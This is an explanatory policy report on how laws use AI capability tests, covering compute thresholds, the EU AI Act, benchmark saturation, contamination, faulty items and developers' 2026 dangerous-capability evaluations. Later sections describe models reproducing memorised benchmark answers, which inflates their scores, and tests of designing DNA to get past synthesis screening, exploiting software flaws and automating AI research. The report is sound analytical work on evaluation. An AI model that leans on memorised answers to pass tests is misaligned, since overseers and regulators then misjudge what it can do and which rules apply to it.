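# Keeping AI capability tests in law up to date

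## How laws come to depend on capability tests

A capability test is a structured assessment of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have turned to these tests to identify the most capable models, because they want to place heavier duties on them. A test result can also determine whether a developer must, for example, add safeguards before release. In both cases, a legal duty depends on a test score, and the people who wrote the test may never have intended it for legal use.

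### Benchmarks, evaluations and legal thresholds

The most familiar kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might have 500 chemistry questions, and a model that answers 430 correctly would score 86 percent. Because the questions and scoring stay the same for every model, people can use the scores to compare AI models.

The wider term "capability evaluation" covers any structured test of what a model can do, including benchmarks, sessions in which experts probe a model for a dangerous skill, and trials with human users. In such a trial, testers might compare how far beginners get on a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

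A legal threshold is the score or level at which a legal consequence begins. For example, a hypothetical statute might require an outside audit of every model that scores 80 percent or more on the chemistry benchmark. A model with 400 correct answers would need the audit and a model with 399 would not, even if the one question separating them was badly worded. Any threshold has this drawback, but it also lets both developers work out whether they need an audit without asking a lawyer.

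### Why lawmakers look beyond training compute

Most frontier AI laws (laws aimed at the most advanced general-purpose models) base their main threshold on training compute rather than capability tests. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as high, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

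*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two advantages of using compute to set a law's scope. Outsiders can measure and verify it, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will cover them. Developers can't get a test score that early because the model doesn't exist yet.

Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The same paper warns that definitions built from nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a threshold that caught every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill. He warned that smaller, specialised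 models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered.

Legislators have tried to close the gap by naming the technique that creates it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models, which developers make cheaply by training on a larger model's output. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 prompted the idea. It also explains that the tier would have failed because some other technique could produce small, powerful models that it didn't cover. The final act has no tier for distilled models.

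A test score avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the developer achieved it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from the developer of the Claude models, starts with thresholds based on compute and money but acknowledges that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Four places where a test can sit

A legislature that wants to rely on a test has to decide where to write it down, and that choice largely determines who can change the test later.

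The first option is to write the test into the statute itself, as Virginia's legislature did in 2022 for police use of facial recognition. Under § 52-4.5 of the Code of Virginia, the state's purchasing division could not approve a system unless the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had evaluated it in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm also had to reach "at least 98 percent true positives" on a relevant NIST dataset. According to the Security Industry Association, a trade group, no other state had previously required a NIST evaluation (*Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean*, 2022). Facial recognition is very different from a general-purpose model, but the drafting problem is the same. The section also required "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender but, unlike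 the true-positive requirement, set no number, so a vendor would have had a much harder time knowing whether it complied.

The second place is a rule that an agency makes under a statute. For example, the Virginia Department of General Services issued a *DPS Directive* on approved facial recognition algorithms, which restates the NIST test and pass mark that the legislature had already chosen. A statute can instead describe the ability in general terms and let the agency pick the test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* leans towards this split for capability-based definitions, with the broad description in the statute and specific, measurable criteria in the regulation. Agencies can amend their rules faster than a legislature can amend its acts, and they usually have more technical staff. But they lack a legislature's democratic standing, and a court can strike down a regulation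 on grounds that would not apply to a statute.

A third way is for a law to rely on a code of practice or a technical standard. Developers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSIS, legislators wrote broad duties into the Act and left the detailed measures to the code because the technology was immature. Harmonised standards can serve a similar purpose. European standards bodies draft them at the European Commission's request, and developers who follow them are presumed to comply once the Commission cites the standards in the EU's Official Journal. The proposed FRONTIER Act (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would go further by letting licensed private assessors choose the tests. Each applicant for a licence would have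 to submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, along with a plan for keeping them current.

Fourth, a law can leave the test to a document that the regulated company writes for itself, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does. The act's scope depends on compute and revenue, and its heaviest duties fall on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack. Each company therefore chooses its own test and threshold, and the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes. These duties already apply, according to the National Law Review.

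### The wording of the EU AI Act

Of the enacted frontier AI laws, the EU AI Act gives benchmarks the most explicit role in deciding which models fall under its strictest tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is, roughly, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on technical documentation and copyright. Providers of models in the strictest tier must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

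A model can enter the tier by either of two routes, both in Article 51(1), which the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives as it stood on 27 July 2026:

- Under point (a), a model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
- Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

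Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so it is placed in the tier before anybody has tested it. Below that figure there is no presumption, and classification depends more on benchmarks. Compute is the weakest guide to capability for these models, the efficient ones that reach high ability with modest training compute.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, at point 64, defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative and contains no score. No single score could express it for long, because each new leading model shifts the comparison. On a literal reading, a model could meet the definition on the day of its release and fall short a year later without having changed. The definition doesn't specify a date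 for the comparison or how many models to compare against. The word "recorded" implies that somebody has measured the leading models, but the definition leaves open which tests to use.

Annex XIII fills in some of this for the Commission's own decisions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints it in *Annex 13*. It has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
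- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each
- "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model"
- its impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The benchmark criterion lists some things to consider: how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The annex does not specify how to measure any of these abilities or how to weight its seven criteria. Its only figure is for market reach, where a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact.

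The Act's closest thing to a quality requirement is Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, under which thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Act doesn't name a test. Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for supplementing the benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. An external study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research service, proposes identifying high-impact models by their results on a set of existing benchmarks. The study is scientific advice and has no legal force.

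### How few laws name a test

Very few laws in force anywhere name a capability test, and as of December 2026 the frontier AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois do not. CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026, a mix of state bills, enacted laws and voluntary commitments. The criteria it describes for deciding who or what is covered are compute, training cost, developer revenue or spending and, in the EU, direct designation; none is a score on a named benchmark. The comparison includes no Asian law, so it does not show whether the same is true worldwide. A federal statute might change US law on this point, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act would also set its scope by compute and money.

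Even Virginia's example is no longer in force. The 2022 act had an expiry date, and the Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which trains the state's prosecutors, listed it in its *2026 Legislative Update* among the acts expiring that year. What replaced it can be seen in the parallel provision for campus police, § 23.1-815.1 of the Code of Virginia, which included the NIST test and the 98 percent mark until 1 July 2026. The version in force since then mentions neither and forbids campus police to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it.

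The United States has an official test that the public cannot see. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 tells federal agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The agencies had until 1 August to build the process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Designated models can then enter a voluntary programme of early government access, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. The order therefore ties an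 official capability threshold to a test, but a model's score creates no binding duty.

### Certainty against currency

Virginia's old statute and the federal order sit near opposite ends of a trade-off between rules that are easy to check and rules that are easy to update. In 2025, a company selling face-matching software to the Virginia police could look up its algorithm in a NIST report and see whether it met the 98 percent threshold. But the legislature had fixed both the test and the threshold in 2022. If nearly every product on the market eventually passed, or if police needs moved away from what NIST's datasets measured, the requirement would have stayed the same until the legislature amended it.

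Officials running a classified process can switch to a better test at any time, but that flexibility leaves developers uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm advising technology companies, points out that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. The EU's wording is public, but it also leaves developers uncertain, though less so. A developer whose strong model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP knows that benchmarks count but cannot look up which ones, or what score is too high.

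Where a definition is unclear, some companies will spend money on duties they do not have, and others will face penalties for missing duties they do have. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds the cost of litigation over who is covered. Delay in naming tests can also leave parts of a law unworkable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in June about a proposed federal framework. It said that cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities all lack agreed evaluation methods, and that the proposal would have a government centre develop them later with the firms being tested.

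There is a reasonable case for leaving these laws vague. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, defends the state laws' reliance on transparency on the ground that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If that is right, a named test is a prescriptive rule that will go out of date especially quickly. But even if the legislature names no test, someone still has to decide what to run on the model and what result is too high. Developers then have to guess how their models will be judged, which a named test would tell them until it went out of date. The difficulty for drafters is to let the test change while keeping the legal threshold clear, and to decide who may change it.

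## Why capability tests stop being informative

A law that names a capability test keeps relying on it even as models improve and test questions leak onto the internet. Mistakes in the test can also go unnoticed for years. Leaked answers and badly written questions can put a model on the wrong side of the law's threshold. These problems can do more damage than the best models all scoring near the top, which is the usual complaint but may do no harm when the threshold is fixed.

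### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the top, that it no longer separates them. This usually happens because models improve while the questions stay the same. Suppose the five leading models now answer between 485 and 490 of the chemistry benchmark's 500 questions correctly. A regulator can still tell a model that answers 300 correctly from one that answers 480, so the hypothetical audit threshold of 80 percent works as it did before. More models cross it only because more of them can do the chemistry.

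The test becomes a problem when the legislature wants a stricter tier for the most capable models, because those models miss only 10 to 15 questions. Two equally able models could easily differ by four or five questions by chance, so a 99 percent threshold would sort the leading models more or less at random. The EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact" capabilities has a similar weakness because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. If a strong model and a much stronger one both score 98 percent, a regulator who relies on that test will treat them as equally capable.

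When a test has no maximum score, saturation shows up as a wide margin of error. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. The result would have settled whether the model met a five-hour threshold, but not whether it met a 24-hour one.

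### A formula for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect saturation from public leaderboards. The paper calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models can reach in practice. If only the first condition holds, it calls the test stagnated. For example, the top models may all score around 40 percent, but the scores of a better generation could spread out again.

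Their saturation index, S, runs from 0 to 1. It needs only the number of test items, n, and the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions:

- The effective sample size is m = n^α. The default is α = 0.5, which makes m the square root of n.
- The standard error of the gap, roughly the size of difference to expect from chance, is SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
- The gap measured in standard errors is R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
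- The index is S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to chance, S falls towards 0. The paper labels an S below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

The square root is a practical choice. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the authors did not want the largest ones to dominate the results. Ordinary sampling theory would use n itself, which gives very different answers. Take an invented test with 1,000 items on which the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth scores 88 percent. With the default, m is about 31.6, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points and R is 0.25, so S is about 0.94. If all 1,000 items count, the standard error is 1.4 points, R is 1.43 and S is about 0.13. The same calculation on the paper's figures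 for MATH-500, a real set of mathematics problems, gives much the same pattern:

| Test | Items | First and fifth scores | S with √n (default) | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 1,000 | 90% and 88% | 0.94 (very high) | 0.13 (low) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% and 98.2% | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |

Using the full sample size gives MATH-500 a "low" label even though the top five models all score above 98 percent, so it isn't obviously the better choice.

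Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the settings they chose. When they used the full sample size instead of its square root, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) kept the same label. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3 percent did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases, where 1 means identical rankings. Akhtar and colleagues take this as a sign that the index is sound, and add that most benchmarks that changed label moved only to a neighbouring one. They also describe the labels as summaries of a continuous score, not as strict thresholds.

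A legal trigger would turn them into strict thresholds. Suppose a law obliged an agency to replace any test whose S exceeded 0.7. The agency and a developer could reach opposite conclusions from the same leaderboard unless the law also fixed α and the number of models to compare. The law would also have to name the leaderboard and the date, because leaderboards for the same test differ and many are out of date. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and one missing score can change which model comes fifth. Because the rank order is steady, an agency with twenty tests could instead look first at those with the highest S and leave the decision on replacement to experts.

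The index also leaves out half of the paper's definition. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so S measures only how close the top scores are to each other. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly refresh the questions, has an S of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79 percent. A cruder rule, such as replacing a test once the best score is within one point of the ceiling, would keep LiveBench in place, which may be better because models still have room to improve on it.

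### Which tests saturate

To find out what makes some tests last longer, Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew most of these from 61 reports that developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports included 190 benchmarks, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards. They then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. They compared the benchmarks on 14 properties that might affect saturation, including age, size, question format and who wrote the questions.

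By the default index, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count would be smaller if the index used the full sample size instead of its square root. It also reflects the models of the time. The paper's example scores come from 2025 models such as GPT-5, so more of the 60 have probably saturated since.

Older tests were somewhat more often saturated, at 54.5 percent of benchmarks over 60 months old compared with 42.9 percent of those less than 24 months old, but this trend is not statistically significant on its own. In a joint regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Older tests and those with fewer items were more saturated. The effect of size is partly built in, because the formula for S includes the number of items, n, so the same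 gap between models produces a lower score on a larger test. Larger tests can detect smaller differences between models, but we can't conclude from the regression that they also stay difficult for longer.

The saturation rate among young benchmarks may matter more to a legislature than the trend. More than two in five benchmarks under two years old had already saturated, so choosing a new one gives limited protection.

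Several popular safeguards made no clear difference. Open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple choice. Tests in several languages seemed to hold up better than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 32.9 months against 48.9. Private test sets showed no benefit either, and the paper advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Secrecy also has a separate purpose, keeping the answers out of training data, and a test can do that well and still saturate.

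Tests written by experts were less saturated than other tests of similar age, and some, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated through long use. But the groups differed a good deal in age, and the paper concludes only that expert design may help. Expert design is a sensible, though not strong, reason to prefer one candidate test over another.

The study also found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous questions. In slides on the paper, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled. They add that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance may be especially vulnerable, since officials often can't update them as fast as the tests become outdated.

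### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions, answers, or close variants of them. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which can include published benchmark questions and online discussions of their solutions. A model that has seen an answer may repeat it without having the skill the question was meant to test. Akhtar and colleagues cite work by Balloccu and others, who found that two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

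SWE-bench Verified shows how this can ruin an important test. It has 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes a set of software tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after expert programmers had picked the problems from a larger set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects it to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for sorting its models by danger. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. No law depended on the score, but the benchmark helped inform a risk threshold, much as a legal test would.

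OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty items. The first sign of contamination was that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named exactly "edit_only", which the problem description did not require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

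OpenAI then built an automated check. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each problem and up to 15 turns to draw out what three models had memorized: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer. All three models reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Gemini did so from little more than a problem's ID number. This showed that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points it had added to their scores.

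In a law, those extra points could wrongly put a model over the threshold. If extra duties began at 80 percent, a model that can solve 76 percent of the problems by itself and remembers the answers to another 5 percent would face duties meant for more capable models. Where a high score earns permission, as with the 98 percent mark in Virginia's old facial recognition statute, an inflated score can get a weak product approved. Under a relative standard like the EU's, if the leading models owe part of their scores to memory, a new model that was not trained on the test answers may look less capable by comparison and escape the strictest tier.

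OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and using canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers find and remove test material from training data. It switched to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same check found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. It also calls for more tests that experts write privately, though it acknowledges these take a lot of resources.

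### Faulty test items

OpenAI's second reason was that many problems in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct answers. The cause lies in how the benchmark's makers built it. The programmers of each project had written the software tests to check their own fixes, and the benchmark reused those tests to grade everybody else's. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

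- In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8 percent the tests were too wide and checked for work that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

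OpenAI chose 138 problems that models tended to fail, so the flaw rate across all 500 is lower than the 59.4 percent it found. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all 82 would score roughly 84 percent. If a law set its threshold at 85 percent, a highly capable model might never reach it through ability alone. Overly strict grading typically causes this kind of legal error, where a model that has the ability stays outside the law. Newer models have since scored above 90 percent, so they must be passing some of the flawed problems through memory, good guesses about what the tests require, or both.

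These faults are hard to find in advance. Before OpenAI released the benchmark, three experts had independently reviewed each problem specifically to remove items like these. The flaws became important only when models had solved most of the sound problems and the flawed ones made up much of what was left. A legislature that carefully checks a test before adopting it could still find, a year or two later, that the problems models have yet to solve are largely flawed.

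A test can shrink further when some of its problems don't work on the evaluator's systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 of 500 problems that work on its systems. An 80 percent threshold would require 400 correct answers on the full set but 388 on Epoch's, so a law would have to specify which set to use.

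### Obsolescence

A test is obsolete when it no longer measures the ability relevant to the law, even if its data is uncontaminated, its answers are correct and scores are well below the maximum. Leaderboards and contamination checks won't reveal this, so somebody has to compare success on the test with success at the real task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in September, describes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. A model reaches Anthropic's "low concern" mark if it meets all five grading criteria for all ten target pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. That result looks reassuring, but Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.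 The automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would fail in reality. Under a law tied to this test, the result would have counted as below the threshold every time, and regulators could not have told from the score alone that anything was wrong.

A test can also become obsolete when it no longer measures the part of an ability that matters most. METR originally measured time horizons using tasks whose answers a computer could check. Models have improved quickly on such tasks, partly because developers can train on them automatically. Research also requires judging which problems are worth working on, which is much harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and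 METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A law on automated AI research that relied only on checkable tasks would therefore overstate what these models can do.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers' tests for dangerous abilities are the closest current equivalent of capability tests with legal weight. Anthropic uses one compliance framework to meet both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and its system cards report how models compare with the thresholds in that framework. The 2026 cards show how the company decides when a test can no longer determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

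In biology, fixed marks are still informative for Anthropic's first, lower threshold, which concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and it reported scores of 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1. On a set of virology questions with images, the mark is the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold, and it applies the safeguards for it.

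The image test is much less useful for ranking models that score far above the experts. Anthropic had recently updated it to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, but a law that put a heavier duty on the higher-scoring model would have moved that duty from Opus 5 to Mythos 5 because of a software update.

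These scores are also of little use in judging whether a model meets the second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons and depends on whether the model can stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not meet it, relying heavily on weaknesses that experts saw when they worked with the model, such as poor strategic judgement and few original ideas. Experts can also disagree widely. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic had already called its decision on the second threshold for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Reviewing the card for the next version in November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the second threshold, but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what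 higher number would have counted as crossing it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is the closest example of the legal problem. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test "appears saturated" and its targets are simulated people. But the model would have reached the legal threshold under a statute that named only the test and the score.

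Cyber tests have held up better in some respects. Mythos 5.1 clearly beat the older Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in Anthropic's card, so they could still separate these two models. But deciding whether a model had reached the hardest threshold again required judgement. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its coming Astra model. By the September release, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), relying on the security company NeuralTrust AI, reported that the model had scored 100 percent on one test of exploiting software flaws. If so, regulators could not set a higher threshold on that test.

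The problem is most severe for AI research and development, where the worry is that models could speed up their own improvement. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

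Anthropic's own threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress and whether the model could replace its research staff, not on a benchmark score. Anthropic answered no to both questions for Mythos 5.1. These questions are closer to the real concern than any set of puzzles, but outsiders will find them harder to check, and the answers can be just as contentious when a model is near the threshold. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the next version stays below the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times.

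A legal threshold of "80 percent or more" allows for two results, but these developers have repeatedly faced a third, in which the test doesn't show whether the model has the capability. Anthropic applied its biology safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the first threshold. For AI research, it used other evidence to conclude that the model was below the threshold. Both decisions may be right, but each determines who bears the risk when a test is uninformative. If a law names a test without a rule for inconclusive results, whoever runs the test decides who bears that risk.

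## A worked case: the benchmark set proposed for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats benchmarks as evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, but it doesn't name any benchmarks or set a score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests six tests, a formula that combines the results, and a cut-off. The tests were standard choices in early 2025, but by September 2026 at least one independent tester had stopped running two of them on new models, and OpenAI had dropped another.

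The proposal is expert advice, and no EU legal text has adopted its tests or formula. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), assembled a pool of 15 outside experts and published six of their studies in October 2025 to inform how the Act is applied. The JRC's editors warn readers not to take the studies as the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to find models with high-impact capabilities, but leave open whether it would be suitable for legal classification under Article 51.

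### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five criteria for a test:

- It is generally accepted. More than 100 citations would be one sign, and regular use in developers' own comparisons another.
- It measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the rest of the set misses.
- It is not saturated. They count a test as saturated when the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of its ceiling.
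- It is public, with every question available, if developers are to test their own models.
- It is affordable. They suggest asking whether a run costs more than $1,000, or takes one skilled person more than three days.

They would give the body that picks the tests a lot of discretion, partly because citation counts are arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick. They then propose six tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | The authors' view of saturation in 2025 |
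|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions in 14 academic subjects | Possibly close |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level science questions | Clearly not saturated in February |
| MATH level 5 | Solve 1,324 hard problems from mathematics competitions | Apparently not saturated in February |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | Plausibly saturated in May |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of 500 problems) | Fix faults in real software | None given |
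| MLE-bench ("lite" version) | Do machine-learning engineering tasks | None given |

So the authors already doubted HumanEval five months before the JRC published their study. They included the last two tests because the tasks require a model to use tools over many steps, which the other four tests don't measure. They shortened both to save money.

Whether a test is affordable depends on the model. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions. At the prices and token counts listed on the *MMLU Pro* page of Vals AI, an independent testing company, one run on Claude Fable 5.1 would cost well over $1,000, while one on Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost well under that. For expensive tests, the authors propose that the regulator specify a subset of the questions.

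### From four scores to one number

To combine the tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single number can stand in for much of a table of results. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures how the models differ. It works like this:

1. Run many models, from weak to strong, on every test. The authors ran 33 models on the first four tests.
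2. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by a measure of how far the scores spread. Otherwise, a test with widely spread scores would dominate.
3. Find the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, which the authors interpret as general capability.
4. Convert the weights so that anyone can apply them to raw scores.

Let M, G, L and H stand for a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions. The result is:

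score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier only because the models' scores on it were closest together. After adjusting for that spread, the four tests contribute almost equally, between 23 and 26 percent each. The paper therefore also proposes a simpler version, close to a plain average, on the grounds that it would lose very little and be easier to explain. Neither version has weights for SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench, because those two tests were not run. A regulator who wanted all six tests would need new data and a new formula.

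The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, the authors chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 0.99. Putting GPT-4o's four results into the printed formula gives 0.98, so the model would narrowly miss the threshold it defines. The difference is only due to rounding, but a legal text would have to specify how many decimal places count.

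A single number captures most, but not all, of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In the data behind the proposal, the first component explained 69 percent of the variation and the second another 18 percent. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a higher share for the first component, 79.4 percent, in a sample of frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that a single capability number predicts most benchmark scores well, but it cites an analysis with a second component that identifies models strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Such a model would lose points on MATH level 5, and the formula would give it no credit for its ability to do long software tasks, which may be what worries a regulator most.

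The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four tests, the rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. With 33 models, this means about 20 of the 528 possible pairs changed order. That is stable enough for a general ranking, but small changes can move the few models near a legal threshold across it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it over the threshold.

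### The screening steps

Running every test on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to screen out weaker models early. The percentages are illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65 percent is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. The cut-offs are 40 and 45 percent.
3. Run the remaining tests and calculate the overall score.

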